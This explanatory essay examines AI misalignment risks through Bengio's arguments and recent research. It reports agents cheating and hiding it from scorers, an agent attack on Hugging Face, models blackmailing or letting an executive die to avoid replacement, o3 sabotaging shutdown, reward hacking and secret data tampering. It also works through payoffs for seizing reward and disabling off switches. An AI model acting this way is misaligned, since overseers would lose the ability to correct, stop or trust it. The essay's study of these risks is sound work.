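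OpenAI identified four causes in the models' behaviour: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and a readiness to adopt goals from other agents. A training run that contributed to the research model had reinforced attempts to find hidden files and grading code, and these attempts had become more common during the run. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other.

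Greenblatt adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, although they tried many ways of hiding their cheating from the scorer. The investigators read about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from one week. Their agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour and reasoning, so they did not judge the company's safeguards.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, also had an incident in the same month. Stokel-Walker reported in August, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, that agents built on both companies' models had taken unauthorised actions online during a safety evaluation. Deception can also be a subgoal. For example, if an agent needs a stranger to accept its code, the quickest way may be to lie about what the code does.

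### Loss of control or bad testing

Bengio considers these incidents an early form of the danger he described in 2023. In *AI Is at a Turning Point*, published in *Time* on 9 September 2026, Bengio (2026) called them "a real-world preview of what it looks like to lose control of AI". Two weeks later he told the UN Security Council that AI agents had acted against instructions and done things that would be crimes if a person did them. He asked for licences and compulsory liability insurance for the most advanced AI, and for a shared system for reporting incidents.

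In his blog post *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Yoshua Bengio traces the agents' behaviour to the two stages of their training. A model that imitates human writing picks up some of the writers' goals, and after reinforcement learning it keeps acting as if rewards were still coming. Bengio therefore suggests predicting what an agent will do by asking what a rational goal-seeker would do, such as cooperating with other agents whose goals overlap with its own. He expects this kind of misbehaviour to become more severe as models improve, unless developers change the principles of training. He adds that words like "seek" are shorthand and do not imply that the systems are conscious, and that his explanation does not excuse the companies.

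The Hugging Face attack fits this explanation only in part. The agents worked together and pursued what they took to be a reward, but they spent days on an attack that could not improve their scores. They also got in each other's way, and some forgot their own tasks. A rational agent can be mistaken about its reward, but these agents also took up goals that other agents suggested, with little thought about whether this would help them. Imitation may explain that better than optimisation does, though under either explanation agents can do harm without being very rational.

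OpenAI's report also supports a more ordinary explanation, that the company ran a dangerous test badly. It set tasks that may have had no solution and had not trained its agents to give up. It also left out safeguards that protect its public products. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. The company was not monitoring the models' reasoning during the original test. The monitoring system it had by late August would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. One team had noticed some of the behaviour in late May, and the staff who dealt with a related problem in early July did not realise what it meant.

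If bad testing was the main cause, better engineering should prevent most similar attacks. OpenAI now isolates its tests more strictly and monitors the reasoning of its strongest models. It is also training models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken, which would add one of the conditions missing from the original goal. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticises the company for treating the problem as mostly mundane. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the independent investigators calls the attack a major warning shot and fears it might be the last.

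Others suspected that OpenAI was advertising. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, security expert Marcus Hutchins called the company's disclosure "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". When a company confesses to an attack by its own model, it also shows customers how capable the model is. Bengio told the Security Council that he understood such distrust, but said many independent experts had confirmed the behaviour. METR and Redwood Research took no payment from OpenAI for their investigation and read the agents' reasoning themselves.

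Poor safeguards made it possible for the agents to attack Hugging Face, but they don't explain why the agents tried. If every agent had refused, as a few did, the same weaknesses in the test would have led to no damage. Bengio is therefore right that the incident reveals a problem with the models as well as with the test. The seriousness of that problem depends on whether safeguards improve as fast as the agents do. Even if the failure rate fell a hundredfold, there would still be many failures if companies ran enough agents.

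OpenAI could still stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so it had not fully lost control of them. In September The Korea Times quoted Bengio as saying that humanity was "losing control" of AI, which describes a process still under way. OpenAI began shutting down the test on 19 July, after a security alert. By then the agents had been able to keep cooperating for 11 days because nobody at the company had understood what they were doing.

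## An AI that takes control of its own reward

In his essay of 22 May 2023, Bengio singles out AI systems that discover they can cheat to maximise their reward. He calls this wireheading, a term for the extreme case in which a system takes control of its reward signal. The word comes from experiments on animals. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner, at McGill University, put electrodes into the brains of rats and let the rats switch on the current by pressing a lever. The current gave the rats pleasure without the food or mates that they would normally seek to get it. In later experiments some rats pressed the lever thousands of times an hour, and some starved when they had to choose between the current and food.

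In ordinary reward hacking, an AI exploits what its reward calculation fails to check, without changing the calculation itself. For example, a model asked to write a program that passes certain tests may copy the expected answers into the program. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* lists this among the things current AIs routinely do. An AI that wireheads changes the reward directly, perhaps by breaking into the computer that stores it.

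Something similar happened in the early 1980s with Eurisko, a program written by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. Eurisko generated rules of thumb and scored each one by the discoveries it led to. One new rule soon had almost the highest possible score. Lenat found that whenever another rule led to a valuable discovery, the high-scoring rule added its own name to the list of rules credited.

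Lenat could delete the rule, but Bengio worries about a system that could foresee the deletion. He argues that once an AI had taken control of its reward, it would stop caring about human feedback and would try to prevent people from undoing the change. Any rule against harming humans might matter little to it compared with keeping the reward coming.

### Why a seized reward is worth protecting

Suppose an agent can give itself the maximum reward of 1 at every step. It has a discount factor of 0.99, meaning that it values a reward one step later at 99 percent of the same reward now. If nobody can interfere, the scheme is worth

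1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100.

If people have a 5 percent chance of ending the scheme for good after each step, each further step counts only 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.9405 times as much as the one before, and the scheme is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9405), or about 16.8. The agent would therefore gain up to 83 by preventing people from ever correcting it.

The agent could also do its job honestly. If honest work earns 0.8 per step and nobody has a reason to stop it, the three options compare as follows:

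| Option | Value to the agent |
|---|---|
| Work honestly | 80 |
| Seize the reward while people can still end the scheme | 16.8 |
| Seize the reward and shut people out | 100 |

This agent works honestly as long as people can catch it. If a failed attempt to shut them out would leave it with nothing, it should try only when its chance of success is above 80 percent. Its good behaviour while weak is therefore poor evidence of how it would behave with more power.

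The incentive depends heavily on how far ahead the agent looks. With a discount factor of 0.5, a seized reward is worth 2 if nobody can interfere and 1.9 if people have the same 5 percent chance of ending it, so shutting them out gains the agent less than 0.1. Developers could try to keep their agents this short-sighted, but they compete to sell agents that can carry out long projects.

### The theory behind the claim

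In December 2023 Bengio told the Senate forum that "theoretical results" show that an AI trained with rewards will take control of those rewards if it is capable enough. In May he had cited a 2014 survey by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, *Utility Function Security in Artificially Intelligent Agents*. The survey concluded that this behaviour, called wireheading, remained an unsolved problem for self-improving systems above a certain ability. Yampolskiy had reviewed several proposed defences, along with the argument of many researchers that a rational machine would refuse to wirehead because it would judge the plan by its current goals. For example, a machine whose goal is to cure patients would not edit its score, because that cures nobody. The survey's conclusion supports Bengio's claim less strongly than a proof that wireheading will happen would.

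The result closest to Bengio's statement is in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne. Bengio thanks Cohen for comments on the Senate statement, and the two later wrote about Scientist AI together. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne imagine a box that displays how well the world is going as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and a computer passes it to an agent as its reward.

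The agent's experience fits two hypotheses equally well. Its reward could be the number on the box or the number the camera reads. To test this, the agent can write "1" on a piece of paper and hold it in front of the camera. The reward goes up because the camera's reading determines it. From then on, the agent's best plan is to keep a "1" in front of the camera and stop anyone from removing it.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably behave like this, with catastrophic results, under six assumptions:

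- The agent is at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses about its surroundings.
- It plans rationally when it is uncertain, and it understands what it could gain by learning more.
- It has no strong built-in bias towards the hypothesis that its designers prefer, here the one about the box.
- Testing the two hypotheses costs it little.
- An agent with enough possible actions can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument rules out, including control of its reward.
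- A sufficiently advanced agent would probably beat people in a contest that it is possible to win.

Engineers can try to make some of these assumptions false, for instance by building in a bias towards the intended goal. Cohen and colleagues discuss designs to which the argument might not apply, including short-sighted agents. Their warning therefore applies to one kind of agent, and greater capability alone does not turn every system trained with rewards into that kind.

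The theory also describes an agent that receives rewards for as long as it acts. Developers usually reward a language model only during training, so there may be no reward to seize after its release, although the model may still act as if someone were scoring it.

### Addicts and corporations

Bengio explains wireheading with two analogies, both based on the difference between the letter and the spirit of a law. Evolution gave animals rewards, such as pleasure, that usually lead them to survive and reproduce. A drug addict gets the pleasure without doing what helps them survive, which satisfies the letter of evolution's "law" but not its spirit.

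A wireheaded AI could endanger people, even though addicts mainly harm themselves and a rat at its lever harms nobody else. Bengio grants that addiction is self-destructive, but argues that for an AI the goals people gave it would become secondary to feeding the addiction. The AI would also need electricity and working computers, and unlike the rat it could plan how to keep them. A better comparison is an addict who harms other people by stealing to pay for next week's drugs.

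The other analogy is with corporations, which Bengio describes as a special kind of artificial intelligence made of people. Society wants companies to provide useful goods without doing harm, but that instruction is hard to enforce, so society gives them a more measurable one, to maximise profit while respecting the law. Companies then find ways to profit that the law fails to prevent, such as forming monopolies.

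Lobbying is the corporate version of wireheading, because it lets companies influence the rules that determine their profits. A paper mill might spend 10 million dollars on filters to meet a pollution limit, or 1 million persuading legislators to raise it. The second plan is cheaper and legal, but the river stays polluted. Bengio adds that a company whose profits far exceed its social value may come to put its own survival above everything else, even the law, and at the extreme become a criminal organisation.

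But an engineer can refuse to build something dangerous, an accountant can leak documents, and a court can fine a company or send its directors to prison. Legislators can turn a lobbyist away, but an AI that edits a computer file doesn't have to persuade anyone. Bengio anticipates this difference by asking readers to imagine a corporation that is smarter than any today and needs no people to carry out its actions. In *AI Scientists*, he also names empathy and the wish for social approval as restraints that machines lack by default.

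The analogy therefore supports only part of his argument. It shows that an organisation can pursue a flawed objective even when most of its members mean no harm. But it gives little idea of how bad the outcome would be without those members, because every corporation so far has had them.

### Whether a small misalignment grows with power

Bengio supports his claim that power amplifies misalignment partly with the example of corporations, which are more likely to find loopholes when they are more powerful. Suppose that one in 10,000 ways of arranging a company's accounts exploits a mistake in the tax code. An accountant who examines 100 arrangements at random has about a 1 percent chance of finding one that works. A department that examines 100,000 is almost certain to find one, even though the mistake in the law is the same size.

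In the FAQ, Bengio adds that large companies can also get the law changed, which small ones can rarely do. By analogy, a flaw in an AI's reward might go unnoticed for years, even in tests of weaker systems, and become dangerous only when a more capable system finds it.

But powerful organisations also attract more scrutiny. Tax inspectors examine large companies more closely, and legislators close a loophole once it costs the state enough. Developers can also put more effort into checking their strongest models. Misalignment grows with power only if a system's ability to exploit mistakes improves faster than people's ability to find and correct them. Bengio has good reason to fear this with superhuman AI, because the people checking the system would be less capable than it is.

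### Whether training with reward makes a system want reward

The main objection to this scenario comes from the AI researcher Alex Turner, who argued in 2022 that training a system with reward does not generally make reward its goal. A neural network gets nothing comparable to the biscuit a dog enjoys. Training makes whatever processing led to the rewarded action more likely, and that processing need not involve any thought about reward.

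*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that illustrates the point. Researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin in a video game, and the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right, and acquired neither the intended goal of collecting the coin nor a desire for reward.

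Some theorems guarantee that reinforcement learning finds the behaviour with the highest reward, but they assume that the system tries every action repeatedly. Turner draws a comparison with heroin, which most people avoid because they do not want to become addicts, even though they know it would be intensely pleasurable. Similarly, an AI that cared about patients might foresee that tampering with its score would train it to care about the score, and so choose not to tamper. Training would then never reinforce tampering.

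Cohen, Hutter and Osborne start with an agent that plans to maximise its reward. Turner asks why training would produce such an agent, which challenges their argument before any of their six assumptions apply.

Højmark and colleagues agree that a model can earn high rewards without representing reward. But they reply that working out which answers the automatic grader will score highly is useful in almost every task, so training on many tasks may favour this strategy. A language model also doesn't have to discover the strategy by accident, because it has read about how developers train AI.

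*Physics of RL* explores this reply with a simplified mathematical model. For example, a system might train on 1,000 kinds of task, each with its own trick, and start out using the right trick 1,000 times as often as it reasons about the grader. Each trick earns reward in only one kind of task, but reasoning about the grader earns it in all of them, so over the whole of training that reasoning earns as much reward as any single trick. In the model, reward-seeking can win even if it is very rare at the start, provided the training is varied enough.

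Such a system might also end up pursuing something slightly different from reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that lead to success in training, and argues that it is not especially likely compared with the others. For example, a model whose goal was to pass every test would get the same scores as one whose goal was reward. Such alternatives make literal wireheading less likely, but the test-passing model would still have a reason to tamper with its tests.

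### When a model learns to cheat

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, tested what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. One cheat made the test program stop early and report success.

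The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it began to misbehave in ways that no reward had encouraged. When they asked about its goals, it reasoned in half of its responses about pretending to be aligned. When they asked it to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time. Ordinary safety training on conversations made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

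One simple remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It still cheated in nearly every case, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 percent. The model with permission earned its reward in the same way, so the sabotage did not come from a desire for reward alone. More likely, a model trained to break rules takes on other traits of a rule-breaker, which it learned from human writing.

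The study supports Bengio's concern that a flaw in the reward can have consequences far beyond the original task. It does not show how often this happens, because the researchers taught the model about cheating and chose tasks where cheating worked.

### Reward-seeking in versions of o3

A model whose goal is to satisfy its grader usually behaves just like one whose goal is to help its users, because the grader rewards helpful answers. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, had to make the two goals conflict. They did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training.

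Researchers wrote thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which OpenAI's grader favoured one thing and OpenAI's leadership favoured the opposite. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another on versions with the preferences reversed. The difference between the copies' behaviour showed whether the model followed the grader or the leadership. The documents never described what AI systems do, so the copies had no example to imitate.

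In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could finish its programming task only by using it. The table gives the share of cases in which the model broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
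| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was more honest than the early one when the documents described a grader that rewarded honesty, but far less honest when they described one that did not. In one case it called its plan "explicit deception" in its written reasoning, then went ahead. A company that tested this model with a grader that rewarded honesty would have seen its behaviour improve.

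Højmark and colleagues also used harmless preferences, such as a choice between single and double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions of the model sided more with the grader. When the documents described a conflict between users and leadership and didn't mention the grader, the results changed much less during training, so the model had not simply become more responsive to any authority.

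They checked the method on models they had trained to please one party. It correctly identified the models trained to please the grader or the leadership, but the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. They attribute this to weak training. The method may therefore be better at measuring how a model changes than at establishing whom it ultimately serves.

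They then applied it to two models that had been trained in reward hacking. On one measure of programming style, this training increased the shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points in the Chinese model Kimi K2.5.

This study weakens Turner's objection but does not refute it. Training with reward can make a model more sensitive to what earns reward, but it does not always do so. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo and o3 differ in too many ways for this one comparison to show why the results differed.

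Breaking a promise to please a grader is also much less extreme than taking control of the grader. The nearest evidence of AIs trying to take control comes from artificial tests. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games with built-in loopholes, one of which involved tampering with the reward. Models trained on the games often learned to exploit the loopholes. Outside such games, the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were looking for a way to trick or tamper with their scorer. None of these systems went on to defend control of its reward against people, the step that makes Bengio's scenario catastrophic.

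### How unrewarded traits spread

Developers do not set out to reward a model for thinking about its grader, so researchers have begun to study how such habits spread. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how natural selection changes the frequency of a gene. In its simplest form, the equation gives the change in a trait's average as

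covariance of reward and trait ÷ average reward.

The covariance measures how strongly a trait and the reward vary together. Suppose a model writes ten answers and five pass a test, earning a reward of 1 each. Four of the ten mention the grader, and three of those four pass. The covariance is 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1, and dividing by the average reward of 0.5 gives 0.2. If training makes each answer more common in proportion to its reward, the share that mention the grader will rise by that amount, from 40 to 60 percent. The trait spreads because answers that mention the grader passed more often, even though the test never checked for it.

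Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a more detailed framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The researchers, some of whom were from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tested it on several models and training methods. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward.

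If this is right, adding more kinds of test, one of the usual remedies for misalignment, could backfire. Researchers could teach the game-playing agent to look for the coin by moving the coin around, because running to the right would no longer work. But a model in the habit of working out what its grader wants can pass each new test too, so more tests might only strengthen that habit.

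## An AI that resists being switched off

If an AI had taken control of its own reward, anyone who switched it off would end that reward, so the AI would have a reason to stop them. An AI could also come to protect itself in other ways. Bengio considers survival the worst main goal an AI could have. In the essay of 22 May 2023 he writes that an entity that aims above all to survive and reproduce, as genes do, is fully autonomous, and he calls this "the most dangerous scenario". His texts describe five sources of such a goal, the last of which he stressed only later:

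- A person orders an AI to keep itself running, perhaps because that person wants AI to replace humanity.
- Designers copy human drives. Evolution gave animals a strong survival instinct because those without it died out, and engineers who build human-like machines may copy the instinct too. Bengio and colleagues add that well-meaning people might do this just to have a more human-like companion.
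- An AI adopts survival as a subgoal, because it can't finish its work once someone has switched it off.
- An AI guards a reward that it has seized.
- A model picks up the drive by imitating human writing. In June 2025 Bengio, in *Introducing LawZero*, asked whether it was still wise to imitate humans, including their moral weaknesses and potential for deception.

Each possible source of an AI's drive to survive needs a different remedy. A law can forbid people from ordering an AI to preserve itself, and engineers can decline to build human-like machines. Neither would help much if survival is useful for nearly every goal, because even an AI built to book trains would then have a reason to resist being switched off. If the drive comes from human writing, developers have to change the training data or remove the drive with further training.

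### Why almost any goal favours staying on

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that an AI with almost any objective would resist being switched off, for example by copying itself. In 2012 Nick Bostrom generalised this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that a few subgoals serve almost any final goal. In his FAQ, Bengio lists survival, power, control, greater intelligence and knowledge as subgoals of this kind.

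The argument assumes only that an agent works out what its goal requires, not that it has a survival instinct or fears death. But there are exceptions. For example, an agent whose only goal is to cure patients has no reason to resist being replaced by one that would cure more of them.

In 2021 Alex Turner and colleagues proved a version of the thesis for Markov decision processes, the simplified worlds in which researchers usually study reinforcement learning. Such a world consists of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for each state. Suppose an agent can either let people switch it off, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among nine others. If someone assigned the ten rewards at random, each state would be equally likely to have the highest, so staying on would be the best choice in nine cases out of ten. With 999 other states, it would be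 best in 999 cases out of 1,000. Shutdown rules out every other outcome, so few assignments of rewards make it the best choice.

The theorem has three assumptions that matter here:

- The agent behaves optimally in a world whose rules it knows.
- It values the distant future as much as the present, so it loses nothing by taking a long route to the best outcome.
- "Most" rewards means most of the possible ones, as if someone had drawn the agent's goal out of a hat.

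Developers don't choose goals that way. A company that rewards its agent for stopping on request has deliberately picked one of the exceptions. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the result in 2022 to many agents that are not optimal, but neither theorem shows that training produces an agent that plans for reward. Turner doubts that training generally does this, as described above.

### The coffee robot

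Stuart Russell gave the example of a robot that fetches coffee during a Facebook exchange in September 2019. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange. Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had just published an article arguing that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. Russell replied that AI could be dangerous without such a drive.

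Suppose the robot earns 1 point for delivering the coffee and nothing otherwise, and a person has a 1 percent chance of switching it off on the way. The robot can press a button that disables the person, and it loses no points for doing so. Its expected score is 0.99 points if it leaves the button alone and 1 point if it presses it, so the best plan is to press it.

LeCun answered that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to build a very powerful machine without safeguards in its objective. In this example a safeguard is indeed easy to add, because the robot gains so little by pressing the button:

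| Penalty for pressing | Leave the button alone | Press the button | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 1 | Press |
| 0.005 | 0.99 | 0.995 | Press |
| 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.98 | Leave it alone |

Any penalty above 0.01 removes the incentive in this case, but a robot with more to lose needs a larger penalty. If it expects to deliver 1,000 cups, and the same 1 percent risk threatens all of them, it gains 10 points by pressing, so a penalty of 0.02 is too small to deter it.

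The penalty also covers only the button, so the designers would have to foresee every other way the robot could avoid being switched off, such as locking the kitchen door, hiding its switch or copying its program to another computer. They could instead penalise anything that makes the robot harder to switch off, but they would need a way to measure that. Talking the owner out of using the switch should count, for instance, but mentioning that the coffee is nearly ready probably should not. LeCun is right that any one loophole is easy to close, but somebody has to find it first, as Russell rightly says.

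Russell would rather leave the robot unsure of what people want. He, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and two other researchers analysed this idea in 2017 as the off-switch game. Suppose the robot estimates an 80 percent chance that its owner still wants the coffee, which would be worth 1 point, and a 20 percent chance that the coffee would do harm, which would be worth −1. If the robot disables the switch and delivers the coffee, its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points. If it leaves the switch working, an owner who never errs will stop it exactly when the coffee would do harm, so its expected score is 0.8.

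An uncertain robot benefits from a working off switch only if the owner is reliable. If the owner makes the wrong choice with probability e, the robot's expected payoff is 0.8 − e, so it should disable the switch once the owner is wrong more than a fifth of the time. A robot that is certain the owner wants the coffee learns nothing from the owner's decision and loses a little whenever the owner makes a mistake.

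### The debate of 2019

Zador thought disabling people would be a poor plan for any robot that isn't all-powerful, since people would retaliate or build armed robots to protect themselves. Russell called this solution "frankly terrifying". Zador added that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its switch. Russell replied that he also wants to prevent a robot that nobody can switch off.

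LeCun pointed out that the robot has no more reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. That is true of a single errand, but many companies want agents for jobs that never end, such as running a computer network. He also expected people to correct bad objectives as they noticed the effects, as Facebook, where he worked, had done when it stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell took this as evidence for his own side, since a large company had given a very powerful system the wrong objective. They disagreed about whether people would have time to make such corrections with a far more capable machine.

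LeCun's most substantial objection was that AI systems of the day were trained in advance and then did their tasks without consulting the objective, so they couldn't devise new strategies for reaching it. This was a fair description in 2019, but it doesn't fit the agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026, which made up their plan as they went along.

Bengio tried to find common ground. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might accept a 99.9 percent chance of solving the problem of misaligned values, while Russell was unwilling to take the remaining risk. He agreed with LeCun that people have more control over a machine's objective than over a person's, and he hoped that machines could learn values instead of following fixed rules. He also liked Russell's idea of a machine that is uncertain and therefore cautious.

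When LeCun proposed using equally powerful AI systems to set the objectives, Bengio answered that networks trained to judge other networks tend to be biased, which can mislead the system they judge. In his last comment, he made an early version of his later claim that power amplifies misalignment, and added that this leaves little time to react. In 2019 he applied the point mainly to companies and governments, and mentioned AI systems as a future possibility.

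### The "new species" analogy

The sceptic in the FAQ suggests designing AI in our own image. Bengio replies that such an AI would "certainly" have a goal of self-preservation, and that building it would amount to creating a new species whose goals differ from ours. He points out that smarter species can exterminate others without intending to. Other hominids have disappeared, as have more than 900 species in the last 500 years.

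Critics deny that machines would have a drive to preserve themselves. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* is named after the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that pleads for its life. In a reply to a reader, Human Progress explains that animals protect themselves because natural selection rewards survival and reproduction, and that a drone has no comparable motive unless someone deliberately builds or evolves that motive into it.

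This is a good objection to the word "certainly". Engineers can copy a human ability without copying human drives. A calculator, for example, does arithmetic without trying to preserve itself. But the coffee robot protects its switch without having evolved, and a language model learns from text written by people, whom evolution did shape. We can't infer much about an AI's goals from the analogy, or from Russell's comparison with gorillas.

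At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, the historian Yuval Noah Harari said that AI agents had shown they "can acquire the will to survive". Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) compares such accounts to ghost stories around a campfire and suggests they are the best advertising an AI company could get. But the accounts come from real experiments, which are more informative than the stories.

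### Blackmail in a fictional company

In 2025 Anthropic published tests of 16 models from several developers. In the best-known test, a model managed email for a fictional company, and the emails showed that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 had the highest blackmail rate, at 96 percent of runs. In a more extreme test, the model controlled the company's emergency alerts while the executive was in mortal danger. Lawfare reports that in 65 percent of simulations the model cancelled alerts it knew would have saved the executive's life.

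These scenarios presented the model with a threat, a means of blackmail and few other ways to keep running. The model might therefore have been continuing an obvious story, or playing along with what it took for a test. One result counts against the second explanation. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1 percent of the samples in which it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5 percent of those in which it stated that the situation was an evaluation. This isn't conclusive, because a model that is continuing a story may also write that the story is real.

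*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research of this kind with attempts to teach apes language. In the 1960s and 1970s, researchers reported that chimpanzees had signed striking sentences, but later analysis found that much of the signing imitated the trainers. The paper argues that AI researchers should rely less on anecdotes, use proper control conditions and avoid describing models as having beliefs and desires without good reason.

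Anthropic later investigated two possible causes of this behaviour. Either the last stages of training had accidentally rewarded it, or the model had acquired it from its original training text and later training had failed to remove it. Anthropic now thinks the second is largely responsible. At the time, nearly all its safety training consisted of conversations in which the model used no tools. The Next Web (2026) quotes Anthropic's researchers as blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

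If so, the blackmail supports the source that Bengio stressed later, imitation of humans. But he worried that models would copy human drives, while Anthropic's explanation is that they copy human stories about machines. Essays warning that an AI may resist shutdown, including Bengio's, are part of the same body of text.

Anthropic then tried several remedies on the blackmail test and similar ones. Training a model on examples of an AI resisting the temptation reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also included reasoning about values, the rate fell to 3 percent. Anthropic got the same improvement from a much smaller set of conversations in which a user faced a moral dilemma and the model gave advice. In another experiment, training on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents describing the character Anthropic wants cut blackmail from 65 to 19 percent.

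Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has passed the blackmail test without failure. That alone doesn't prove much, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero after training on similar scenarios but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations more often than later models. Anthropic acknowledges that its checks can't yet rule out a model taking catastrophic action on its own initiative.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, looked for new failures in models from six developers and found several, again in simulations. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment that would change another model and secretly replaced the data the experiment needed. The researchers deliberately searched for scenarios that produced failures, so their rates don't indicate how often such failures happen in ordinary use. They also mention a real case in which an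 agent published a personal attack on a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code. The agent used pressure much as the models in the blackmail test did, though it was not protecting itself from shutdown.

### A shutdown in the middle of a maths test

Palisade Research, a non-profit, tested resistance to shutdown more directly. A model worked through a series of maths problems and was then warned that asking for the next one would shut down its computer. OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, sometimes even after being told to allow the shutdown.

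Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* describes a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its researchers counted as compliance only an immediate request for the next problem, which is stricter than Palisade's measure of successful sabotage. They changed the instructions step by step:

| Instructions to the model | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems | 7% |
| Solve the problems, and allow a shutdown if a warning appears | 84% |
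| Allowing the shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |

The model also complied every time when the shutdown came after it had submitted its answers. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had resisted because it had two conflicting instructions and it was unclear which took priority. In many of the cases where it didn't comply, its written reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. The clearer instructions also worked on o3. Palisade had tried other clarifications, which reduced sabotage in most models but didn't eliminate it.

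A reader of the post objected that this *is* instrumental convergence, because the model had inferred that a shutdown would prevent it from finishing its task, and the clearer instruction merely outweighed that reasoning. A defender of the study replied that finishing one particular task is a narrow motive and is no evidence that training has given the model a general tendency to preserve itself.

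They are mostly describing the same result in different words. Russell's robot has no general wish to survive either, and it acts only to get the coffee. So the experiment fairly demonstrates both his argument and LeCun's reply. As in the contradictory programming tasks described above, one sentence about priorities removed the problem, but only for a conflict the researchers already knew about.

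### Resistance during ordinary work

In 2026, three groups tried to measure how often agents resist when the scenario isn't obviously dramatic. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, gave agents realistic office and computing jobs. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, inserted requests to stop into recordings of programming work and let the agent check whether each request was genuine using a digital signature. Zhang and colleagues had a simulated person give an agent a decision about its own future.

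| Study | Models | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues | 10 | Taking a shortcut, such as tampering with a shutdown control or another team's budget | 5.1% |
| Biyani and colleagues | 7 | Postponing, refusing or working on after a request to stop | 0.8%, 1.4% and 3.6% on three sets of tasks |
| Zhang and colleagues | 15 | Anything from arguing or stalling to blocking the decision | 26.4% |

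The rates differ so much because the situations were so different. Zhang and colleagues built most of their scenarios to combine many pressures, such as permanent deletion and no later review of the agent's decision. They also counted cases in which the agent protested and then complied. Still, in 70 percent of the cases they counted, what the person needed never happened.

In *Instrumental Choices*, two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of the shortcuts. Telling agents that success was critical had little effect. Blocking the honest way to finish the job raised the shortcut rate by 15.7 percentage points. This suggests that the agents broke rules mainly because they needed to, as one would expect from Russell's argument.

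Many of the agents that Biyani and colleagues tested also put the task first. One agent, ordered to stop because it had used 95 percent of its computing budget, treated the order as a deadline and wrote that it had to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". In tests based on real developers' sessions, 61 percent of the failures to stop came after the agent had confirmed that the request was genuine.

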